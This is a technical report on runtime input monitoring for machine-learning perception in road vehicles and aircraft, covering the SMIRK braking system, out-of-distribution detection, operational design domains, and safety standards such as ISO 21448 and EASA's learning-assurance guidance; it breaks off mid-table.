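# Runtime input monitoring for machine-learning perception in cars and aircraft

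## What a runtime input monitor is and why learned perception needs one

A runtime input monitor is software that checks the inputs of a perception component, such as a pedestrian detector in a car or a runway detector in an aircraft, during operation. When an image, or the situation in which the camera took it, differs too much from what engineers designed and tested the component for, the monitor raises an alarm and the rest of the system disregards the component's output. Engineers need this check because they create the component's behaviour by fitting a model, usually a deep neural network, to a large collection of labelled images, rather than by programming it line by line. The model returns an answer for any image, even when that answer is worthless. The model and the processing steps just before and after it form the machine-learning (ML) component.

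Safety monitors were in use before machine-learning perception. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. The check is the same whatever the obstacle is. But a car should stop for a pedestrian and perhaps only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal does not distinguish the two. A car that stopped for every object would be close to useless. So the car has to rely on the ML component to recognize objects, and the monitor has to account for the possibility that the component is wrong.

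### From camera image to brakes

An emergency-braking system called SMIRK is a convenient running example because Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, test results and full safety argument in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead, the system computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present speed and direction. If this time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to the pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws rectangles (bounding boxes) around apparent pedestrians and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448. If any box remains, the image goes to a second network, the anomaly detector, which flags input unlike the images Borg and colleagues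 used to train both networks. A simple rule check then rejects physically implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If a detection passes both checks, the system brakes.

The anomaly detector is the input monitor in this design. It runs only after the pedestrian detector has found someone, so an alarm can cancel braking but never cause it. SMIRK's developers wanted this because of their hazard analysis. If the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, people may die and the driver can do almost nothing to prevent it. If the system misses a pedestrian, the harm is likely to be worse, but the driver can still brake. This reasoning holds for driver assistance, but in a car without an attentive driver, a monitor that can only cancel braking would do nothing about missed pedestrians, the more severe hazard.

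The monitor also has to be quick, because the car keeps moving between a perception error and its detection, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*. SMIRK's camera supplies ten images per second, so at the system's maximum speed of 70 km/h the car covers almost two metres between images.

### Why conventional software assurance fits badly

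Conventional assurance of safety-critical software starts from a specification of what the software must do. Engineers refine this into a design and then into code, and verify each stage against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed the software part of ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard on hazards from malfunctions, and found that its procedure assumes a complete specification. Nobody has one for perception. They ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules capture such a category only in part, and the rest has to come from examples. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) offers a partial specification that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall. Engineers can use this to filter out some false detections, but it doesn't distinguish pedestrians from other objects under nine feet.

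Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that the training images are the specification. Unlike a specification, which covers every possible input, a training set lists a finite number of them, and nobody can guarantee that the list is representative. Dangerous situations are rare, so the set probably contains few of them. The trained model's agreement with the training images also does not count as verification, because training works by producing that agreement.

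The same paper estimates the damage by scoring how many of the standard's recommended methods remain applicable, with highly recommended methods counted double. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods remain applicable. With a specification, but with a model whose inner workings engineers cannot interpret, testing is almost unaffected (0.97) while verification drops to about a quarter (0.26). These scores are rough because they rest on judgments about what each method requires. They also don't cover the two handicaps combined, which is the typical situation for a pedestrian network. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that engineers cannot fully verify what they cannot fully specify, and that testing remains incomplete. Some errors will therefore reach the road, so cars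 need a way to catch them while driving.

The network's own confidence score looks like the obvious alarm signal. A classifier usually computes it with the softmax function. If the raw scores for n classes are x₁ to xₙ, the probability for class i is

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ)).

These probabilities add up to one over the classes the network knows, so they cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of them. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then fed one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the network gave a digit a probability of 0.95 or more. An alarm set to go off only below 0.95 would have missed all of those. Small pictures of clothing are very different from road scenes, and the experiment gives no error rate for pedestrian detectors, but it does show that a high score doesn't prove the input was suitable.

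A further difficulty is that the monitor doesn't have the correct answer at runtime. Many conventional monitors can measure the quantity they check, but whether a pedestrian is in the road is what the car is trying to find out, so a monitor has to use indirect evidence. Cheng and colleagues list a second sensor, physical laws, consistency from one image to the next, and the network's internal activity as sources of such evidence. An input monitor uses another source, which is how unusual the input is.

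### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can miss an object, report one that is not there, assign the wrong class, or draw a box of the wrong size. On test images, where the true boxes are known, engineers count these errors using intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and cover 5,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.6.

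Whether that counts as a correct detection depends on a threshold. Borg and colleagues chose 0.5, while *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter 0.7 for a runway detector. A predicted box that matches a true one is a true positive, a predicted box without a match is a false positive, and a true box without a match is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose ten images show one pedestrian each, and the detector draws nine boxes, eight around pedestrians and one around a road sign. Precision is 8/9, or 0.89, and recall is 8/10, or 0.80. If one of the eight is the shifted box above, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 turns it into a false positive and its pedestrian into a false negative,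 so the same detector's precision falls to 0.78 and its recall to 0.70.

A detection can count as a false positive even when braking would be correct. In one SMIRK test image, a box contained a person but was counted as a false positive because its IoU was 0.3.

A monitor also makes errors, either accepting an input it should reject (a miss) or rejecting one it should accept (a false alarm). SMIRK's results on 158,066 verification images, with objects up to 80 metres away, show the harm that false alarms can do. The percentages are calculated from Borg and colleagues' counts.

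| | Detector alone | Detector with input monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Precision | 99.8% | 99.98% |
| Recall | 99.9% | 98.0% |

The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid that the detector had misclassified as a person. It also discarded 2,762 correct pedestrian detections. That is a large loss, but SMIRK still met its requirements, which allowed far more missed pedestrians.

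### Operating conditions, familiar data and two kinds of shift

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system or component is designed to work. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane rural asphalt road, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a speed of at most 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian, moving slower than 15 km/h. At night SMIRK is outside its ODD, even if the detector works then.

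An input is in-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if not. The boundary between the two is vague. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step. As the brightness factor rose to four, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No step marks where the photographs become OOD, so anyone who builds an OOD test set has to choose a cutoff.

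Inputs can differ from the training data in appearance or in content. Covariate shift is a change in appearance that leaves the scene's meaning intact, such as fog, snow, dusk or noise from a faulty sensor. The US road-safety regulator found that Tesla's driver-assistance software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the camera's view in the crashes it reviewed, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026). Semantic shift is a change in what the scene contains. Ferreira and colleagues give the examples of an overturned truck, and of people in winter coats shown to a detector trained on summer images. They treat unknown objects separately, such as a dog shown to a model that has no category for dogs, because the model cannot classify them correctly. Dario and colleagues count these as semantic shift too.

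Noise removal or a backup sensor may compensate for a degraded image, but neither helps with a strange object such as an overturned truck. Strange objects can also be harder to detect because they change only a small part of the image. When SMIRK's developers gave their monitor the whole image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not detect a strange object, so they switched to the area around the detected box.

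### Three threats that overlap imperfectly

Dario and colleagues combine these ideas into a division of the inputs that can make an ML component fail.

| Threat | Example for a pedestrian detector | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| ODD violation | Driving at night with a system designed for daylight | Speed, position, light and weather against stated limits |
| OOD input inside the ODD | A pedestrian in permitted conditions whose clothing resembles nothing in the training images | The image against the training data |
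| Error on a familiar input | An ordinary pedestrian in daylight whom the detector overlooks | The network's internal values or its output |

An input monitor checks for the first two, and it can do so before the network runs. The last kind of error can be detected, if at all, only after the network has processed the image. SMIRK instead runs its monitor after the detector, because the monitor needs the detector's box to select which part of the image to check.

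Familiar inputs don't always fall inside the ODD, although Dario and colleagues draw them that way, reasoning that developers collect training data to represent the ODD. When the team checked an existing set of runway images, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images, or 64%, met the ODD it had defined.

More important for judging a monitor, a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as all inputs x for which the model's answer f(x) equals the true answer Ω(x). An out-of-model-scope input is therefore one that this particular model gets wrong. In their examples, the network correctly classified a picture of a cat at four times its original brightness but classified an unaltered picture of a frog as a ship. It also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

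SMIRK's false alarms fit the same pattern. The verification images showed three kinds of pedestrian that were within the ODD but absent from the training images: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 correct detections that the monitor discarded, 2,546 were of the construction worker. His work clothes may look least like anything in the training images, but the counts alone are not enough to confirm this.

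Guérin and colleagues tested how much the mismatch matters by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one, on 27 combinations of image sets with two networks each. When the unfamiliar images showed unknown kinds of object, the detector still let through more than 7% of the network's errors in the median experiment. With altered images, it did worse and also rejected many correct answers. These percentages depend on the mix of images in the test. On a road where nearly everything is familiar, a larger share of the errors would fall on familiar images, so perfect OOD detection would catch a smaller share of them.

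Guérin and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. This is hard to dispute as a way of scoring a monitor on labelled data. The ODD and the training data still matter, because a correct answer in unfamiliar conditions may be luck, which is little evidence that the network will be right about the next image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) addresses a similar concern by redefining "out-of-model-scope". Under its definition, an input is in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its prediction is known to rely. The term has no settled meaning yet, so a specification that uses it should state which definition it intends.

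### Checking one image and tracking a fleet

Monitoring also has a broader sense in machine learning, in which software collects a deployed model's inputs and predictions over time, computes statistics and alerts engineers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications on this practice. The typical concerns are data drift, in which the inputs gradually diverge from the training data, concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, and the slow loss of accuracy that results from either. A car maker might compare this winter's images from thousands of cars with last year's, and then retrain the detector.

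An on-board input monitor has to judge each image before the car acts on it. In SMIRK's system tests, the median processing time was 22 milliseconds and the longest was 52. Statistics that work for a fleet do not work for judging a single image. For example, a set of images can be defined as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. Guérin and colleagues note that this definition removes much of the vagueness and is suited to detecting a decline over time. But it does not determine whether any one image in the set is OOD.

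## Deriving the monitoring requirement for a road vehicle

Automotive safety standards require a manufacturer to find the situations in which a vehicle function could cause harm and to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but they largely leave the choice of measures to the manufacturer. Researchers sometimes write that the standards demand input monitoring, which is a stronger claim than the published texts support. The requirement for an input monitor comes from the hazard analysis for a particular function, and it is only as strong as the reasoning in that analysis.

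### Why a detector without faults can be dangerous

ISO 26262, the standard that Salay and Czarnecki reviewed, covers malfunctions. Engineers who apply it identify the hazards that a malfunction could cause, set safety goals, and then work to prevent or control hardware failures and systematic faults. Examples include a memory error that corrupts the camera image and a programming mistake that swaps two coordinates.

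A pedestrian detector can mistake a traffic cone for a person and make the car brake hard, even when the camera and processor work correctly and the software runs as written. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the older standard assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with faults that make the vehicle deviate from it. ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its introduction singles out functions that use machine learning as a case where these hazards matter.

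The central term is functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that nobody listed, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range. It does no harm until a specific condition in a driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency-braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstances that lead to the mistake. An activated insufficiency makes the component produce a wrong output, which alone or together with errors elsewhere can make the whole vehicle behave dangerously.

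ISO 26262 therefore covers a monitor's check for images corrupted by a failing camera, and ISO 21448 covers its check for unfamiliar objects in uncorrupted images.

### Guidance, requirements and law

In ISO's documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract makes them compulsory, so a "shall" otherwise binds only companies that claim to conform.

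ISO describes ISO 21448 as an argument framework and guidance on measures for design, testing and operation. The document also has normative clauses. Borg and colleagues read it as setting high-level requirements for what a developer must show, while leaving each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The definitions and clause headings do not mention an input monitor. ISO's example for the operation phase is field monitoring of incidents, which tracks a fleet rather than checking each image.

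ISO's definition of fallback comes closer to describing a runtime check. Fallback is the response, by the driver or the system, to a failure, a detected functional insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples are leaving the ODD and a sensor blocked by ice. At driving automation Levels 1 and 2 the driver must respond, at Level 3 a user must be ready to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system handles the fallback itself. One can infer from this definition that a Level 4 car needs some way to detect these conditions, but not whether it should compare images with its training data.

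ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. In its introduction, ISO (2024) explains that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product, so the document concentrates on how to build a safety argument for each project. It also includes general requirements and a clause on measures during operation, which covers technical safety measures, field data and retraining. The guidance also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. SMIRK's input monitor is a neural network, so a company following the document would have to argue that both the monitor and the detector are safe.

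Papers differ in how strongly they connect this document to runtime monitoring. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the document recommends deriving AI safety requirements from several sources, including the definition of the input space and insufficiencies found in operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists runtime monitoring of AI behaviour as part of the document's lifecycle. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a particular runtime monitor as contributing to the document's clauses on operational monitoring and risk control. These descriptions may all be correct, but a monitor can help a company satisfy a clause that doesn't require one.

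Two other voluntary documents cover self-driving vehicles, so they don't apply to SMIRK, which is a Level 1 system. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification, has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. UL 4600, an American standard, is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also requires the developer to keep checking that argument against operational data.

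UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved its first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026. The regulations apply from Level 3 upwards, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that one of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating states object. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

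The session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the UN texts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. According to the law firm Sidley, in-service monitoring in the draft of the second text, a global technical regulation, means that manufacturers need processes to monitor operation, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. These are again duties to track a fleet. The same draft requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records negotiations over guidance on operation outside it. An on-board check of operating conditions is therefore easier to justify from the UN texts than a check for unfamiliar objects.

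National and regional rules differ in whether they are binding. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets binding approval rules for fully automated vehicles, and GlobalAutoRegs reports a mandatory Chinese standard for Levels 3 and 4. US federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the safety case and data monitoring among the possible chapters of an update to that guidance.

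ISO is also revising its own documents. It has registered a revision of one part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2024), started on a second edition of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2026), and registered the first part of a full ISO 8800 series (ISO, 2026). ISO plans a second part with general requirements for AI safety, so the present wording may become firmer.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition; revision of Part 9 on ISO's work programme since October 2024 | Voluntary |
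| ISO 21448 | First edition, June 2022; second edition at working-draft stage since July 2026 | Voluntary |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; Part 1 of the new series on the work programme since October 2026 | Voluntary |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First edition, 2025 | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | First edition, 2020, with later revisions | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | In its objection period, not in force | Binding, once in force, on states that apply it |
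| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | In force; current consolidated text from March 2026 | Binding in the EU |
| GB 44721:2026 (China) | Covers new vehicle types from July 2027 and all types from July 2028 | Mandatory |
| US federal guidance | Update under way since July 2026 | Voluntary |

### From ghost braking to a monitor requirement

None of these documents states the requirement in a ready-made clause, so engineers have to derive it through the SOTIF process. That process sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the risk of braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which SMIRK's developers call ghost braking, the four areas are as follows.

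| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have tested a cone, and the detector ignores it | Engineers have found that the detector takes a certain road sign for a person |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has tested a rolling hay bale, but the detector would ignore it | Nobody has tested a rolling hay bale, and the detector would take it for a person |

Analysis and testing reveal unknown hazardous scenarios, and design changes then make the known ones harmless. Some hazardous scenarios always remain unknown, and the developer has to estimate whether the risk from them is small enough.

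The derivation for SMIRK's pedestrian detector, reconstructed from Borg and colleagues, runs as follows.

1. **Hazard.** The top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Ghost braking, which can kill and which the driver can hardly prevent, breaks the "only if" half.
2. **Triggering condition.** Something other than a pedestrian, such as an animal or a traffic cone, is on a collision course. The radar correctly reports an object, and the detector wrongly reports a person.
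3. **Treatment of known conditions.** Engineers can train and test with the objects they have thought of. SMIRK's developers included pictures of cylinders, with no pedestrian to find, among the development images. They also set the detector's confidence threshold so that it produced about one false positive per thousand images on development data.
4. **Remaining unknown conditions.** The list of things that can turn up on a road has no end, so no set of training or test images can cover it.
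5. **Monitor requirement.** The engineers cannot name the remaining objects, but they can describe them by a shared property, which is that the training images contained nothing like them. The resulting requirement is that the component "shall reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

The last step is the weak point because it works only if the objects the detector gets wrong also look unfamiliar. Other measures must handle errors on familiar inputs, such as those Guérin and colleagues found.

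The wording also leaves a good deal open. In practice a monitor cannot single out false positives and rejects whatever looks unfamiliar, including real pedestrians. The requirement gives no measure of resemblance, and a monitor that rejected every image would satisfy it. Only SMIRK's other requirements rule that out, by demanding 93% accuracy within 80 metres and at most 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres. A requirement that a supplier could build to, and a tester could find violated, would need to state the following:

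- the distances and operating conditions in which the monitor has to work;
- the smallest acceptable share of false detections on unfamiliar objects that it rejects;
- the largest acceptable share of correct detections that it rejects;
- the time it has for each image, and what the vehicle does after an alarm.

Ideally, the numbers follow from the risk that is acceptable for the whole vehicle. Let *r* be the number of times per kilometre that an unfamiliar object sets off the camera check, *p* the share of those objects that the detector takes for a person, *m* the share of those errors that the monitor misses, and *a* the acceptable number of ghost brakings per kilometre. Then the design has to satisfy

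r × p × m ≤ a.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one ghost braking per million kilometres is acceptable, that the car meets an unfamiliar object every thousand kilometres, and that the detector mistakes 2% of these objects for people. Without a monitor, there would be 20 ghost brakings per million kilometres. The monitor may miss at most one of those 20 errors, so its miss rate *m* can be no more than 5%.

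In practice *r* and *p* are very hard to measure, because they concern objects that nobody has thought of. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a related criticism of ISO/PAS 8800. Users of ISO/PAS 8800 need a vehicle-level risk limit already broken down into error rates for the AI component, and the paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems. SMIRK's developers took their 93% target from a worked example in published guidance, checked in their simulator that it was adequate, and adapted other targets from earlier research, rather than deriving them from a vehicle-level risk limit.

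The same steps lead to a different monitor for a missed pedestrian. The monitor would have to check images in which the detector found nobody, and an alarm would have to make the car more cautious rather than cancel its braking.

### Does the SOTIF process always lead to a monitor?

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*. Following the SOTIF process, they identify automated driving in surroundings too different from the training data as a major hazard, and therefore argue that the process "should result in a safety requirement mandating the inclusion of a DNN supervisor". A DNN (deep neural network) supervisor is what this report calls a monitor. The same sentence appears in an earlier version of the work, *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained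 Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021).

The "should" comes from the researchers, not from a clause in ISO 21448. They were writing about the preliminary 2019 version, a publicly available specification (PAS). They explain that ISO must turn a PAS into a full standard within six years or withdraw it. ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022, and ISO/PAS 8800 has until the end of 2030.

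Henriksson and colleagues also give little attention to the 2022 edition's distinction between triggering conditions and hazards. Unfamiliar surroundings are a potential triggering condition, and the hazard lies in what the vehicle then does. An unfamiliar object is dangerous only if the detector mishandles it and the vehicle reacts badly, and a developer has to show both for the function in question. If the risk is too high, the developer has to reduce it, but a monitor is only one way to do so. Henriksson and colleagues compare three monitors with each other on small photographs, but they don't compare monitoring with other ways to reduce the risk. Their argument is a good reason to consider a monitor in any SOTIF analysis of learned perception, but it doesn't show that a monitor is always required.

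SMIRK's hazard analysis ended with a monitor, and the project demonstrates that engineers can write, build and test a monitor requirement. It is weaker evidence that a team without a prior interest in monitors would have chosen the same measure. Henriksson, Borg and Sathyamoorthy worked on both publications, so SMIRK is not independent support. Its developers had been proposing such monitors for years, and they describe this one as the project's primary contribution.

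### The SMIRK safety case

SMIRK's developers used the SOTIF process to obtain requirements for the system. They then used AMLAS, a method from the University of York, to argue that the ML component meets those that apply to it. The six stages of AMLAS cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method prescribes 34 items of evidence, such as data requirements, test results and a log of erroneous behaviour. Borg and colleagues found that the safety case became large even for one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather.

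SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. It compresses each image by almost 97%, to 1,024 numbers, so it can reconstruct well only the kinds of image it was trained on. The software squares the difference between the original and the reconstruction at each point and averages the results. If the average is above 0.004, the image counts as an anomaly. The developers chose this limit so that the number of validation images the monitor rejected would roughly match the number of outliers among them.

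Two further design decisions limit where the monitor can work. The developers switched it off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable. At 70 km/h the car covers that distance in about half a second. They also made each rejection of an object permanent, whatever later images contain. This prevents the car from braking for a cone that looks familiar in one image, but a single false alarm also cancels braking for a real pedestrian. The rule depends on the ODD, which allows only one object at a time, and would need rethinking for a street with several people.

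The developers used different pedestrians and shapes for development, internal testing and final verification. Engineers from a company that had not helped train the detector led the verification. The component may produce at most one false positive per thousand images within 80 metres. On the verification images, the detector alone produced about 2.1 per thousand, although its threshold had given one per thousand on the development data. Adding the monitor reduced the rate to 0.15 per thousand, which met the limit, but the monitor also rejected many correct detections. False positives can include badly drawn boxes around real people, so these figures are not rates of ghost braking.

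This evidence is narrower than the large number of images suggests, because the images are frames from simulated scenes and successive frames resemble each other. According to the developers, the verification set comprises 1,848 scenarios with three pedestrian figures and only 40 with other objects, half with a cube and half with a pyramid. All 40 objects crossed the road at a right angle and at the same speed. Cubes and pyramids also look much less like people than a scarecrow or a shop dummy does, so they are an easy test for a monitor that has to reject lookalikes. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data particularly limits the validity of the negative examples, the objects for which the car should not brake. This limit is serious because those are the objects the monitor is meant to reject.

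The developers also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with other objects, and repeated them with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings. These tests cover the whole chain from radar to brakes, which tests on single images cannot do, but they use the same simulator and catalogue of figures and shapes.

### Narrower conditions or more sensors instead

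An engineer could accept the entire hazard analysis and still decide against an input monitor. ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions among its measures, so a manufacturer might allow the system to operate in fewer conditions. It might also add a sensor that does not share the camera's weaknesses. Either measure can be simpler to explain to an assessor than a monitor that is a second neural network.

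Narrowing the ODD works well when the car can enforce the limit by simple means, such as using a clock and a light sensor to keep a daytime system from operating at night. It works badly for unexpected objects. SMIRK's ODD excludes every object except a single pedestrian, yet its developers tested with cubes, cones and spheres because such objects can still appear on the road. Drivers also ignore limits, and ISO counts switching on a system outside its ODD as misuse that a developer may have to foresee. A narrower ODD can therefore reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs, but a person or a system still has to detect when the car has left it, and at Level 4 the car must do this itself.

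The case for more sensors is stronger. ISO distinguishes an insufficiency that leads directly to dangerous behaviour from one that does so only in combination with an insufficiency elsewhere. If braking required two sensors to agree that the object is a person, an error in one would no longer be enough to trigger it. SMIRK's radar doesn't provide this protection, because it confirms that there is an object but not what it is. A thermal camera might, since a traffic cone is not as warm as a person. But the second sensor also needs software to recognize people, and if engineers train both networks on the same kinds of scene, one strange object may fool both. Requiring agreement also loses correct detections, as a monitor does, because the car won't brake if either sensor overlooks a real pedestrian.

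A well-chosen second sensor could make an input monitor unnecessary for ghost braking, and SMIRK's results don't rule that out. But a monitor needs no extra hardware, and it can flag objects that nobody anticipated. A manufacturer that requires a monitor for these reasons should record in its safety case which alternatives it considered and how much risk each would have left.

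## Deriving the monitoring requirement for an aircraft or drone

In Europe, an engineer specifying a monitor for an aircraft can start from Issue 02 of the Concept Paper on machine learning, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. EASA asks developers to check during operation that a learned component's inputs stay within the conditions for which they have evidence. The paper is guidance rather than law, and it doesn't state how many bad inputs the monitor may miss, so developers still need a safety assessment to set that number.

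The Concept Paper applies to all the fields that EASA regulates, including drones. It covers systems that advise a person (Level 1) and systems that act while a person oversees and can override them (Level 2). It calls the ML component an "AI/ML constituent".

### Why DO-178C does not fit a trained model

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, as the standard for aircraft software. Under DO-178C, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it, derive tests from the requirements, and measure which code the tests run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

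Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both checks lose most of their value with a neural network. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and no engineer can link a particular weight to a requirement such as "locate the runway's corners to within five pixels".

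The coverage measure fails for a different reason. In a conventional landing program, an instruction might run only in a strong crosswind. If all the tests assume calm air, the coverage report shows that the instruction never ran. A neural network, however, performs largely the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one test image can produce 100% coverage without showing whether the network recognizes a wet runway.

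DO-178C still helps to show that the code running the network carries out its calculations correctly on the aircraft's computer, but it does not help to show that those calculations can detect a runway.

### What learning assurance adds

EASA extends the established methods to the data and the training through "learning assurance". This is all the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle inputs that were not in its training data and tolerate disturbances.

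Developers first define the operating conditions and the required data quality. They collect and label images, divide them into independent sets for training, validation and testing, and train the model. They test the model, transfer it to the aircraft's hardware and test it again, because the smaller onboard computer may produce slightly different results. EASA draws this process as a W. Conventional development forms a V, with design going down one side and verification up the other, and the data and training work adds a second V.

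EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on those the developers used. Evidence of this kind has a condition attached:

If the inputs come from the ODD and are distributed like the test data, the error rate is at most ε.

Developers can support the whole statement before the first flight, but only a check during operation can show whether the "if" part holds. EASA's Concept Paper concludes that, because learning assurance covers the component's function within its ODD, monitoring whether conditions stay within the ODD is an important objective. Unlike the argument for SMIRK, this argument for an input monitor doesn't depend on first finding a particular hazard.

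### The system's domain and the component's domain

EASA describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain (OD) covers the conditions engineers design the whole system for. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions for the ML component and is more detailed, because a description like "daylight with good visibility" is too vague for choosing training images.

| Parameter | System's OD | Component's ODD |
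|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 5 km | At least 8 km |
| Distance to the runway | 500 to 5,000 m | 300 to 6,000 m |
| Image blur from vibration | Not specified | At most 2 pixels |

The component's visibility range is narrower because the detector meets its performance requirement only in clearer air. Its distance range is wider, which EASA allows in exceptional cases where the additional data improves the model. Blur appears only in the ODD because it matters to the camera and the network.

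If visibility is 6 km, the aircraft is within its permitted conditions (its OD), but the detector is outside its ODD. The monitor should reject the image, and the system needs another source of guidance. A monitor that checked only the OD would accept images from conditions in which the developers have no evidence that the detector works.

The permitted range of one parameter can also depend on another. On an approach path between two and four degrees, the aircraft should be about 17 to 35 metres high at 500 metres from the runway, and 175 to 350 metres high at 5,000 metres. The monitor therefore has to check height and distance together. If it checked them separately, it would accept a height of 300 metres at 500 metres from the runway, because each value is acceptable somewhere on the approach.

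Instruments can measure height and distance, but EASA acknowledges that some computer vision parameters, such as the type of weather, need to be defined by their meaning. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), discusses the OD and ODD objectives for a component that DLR researchers tested in flight.

### The monitoring objectives and the evidence for them

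The Concept Paper sets numbered objectives for the "applicant", the company seeking approval. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guideline specifies the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA suggests means of compliance, in general terms, for DA-03, EXP-07, SRM-01 and SRM-02. It suggests none for DA-02, EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-19, so the table's evidence for those four is inferred from their wording.

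| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements that include ODD monitoring, performance monitoring, OOD detection and data recording | Numbered requirements with measurable limits, each linked to a system requirement and a test |
| DA-03 | Define the ODD's parameters and link them to the OD | A list of ranges and dependencies that specialists have reviewed |
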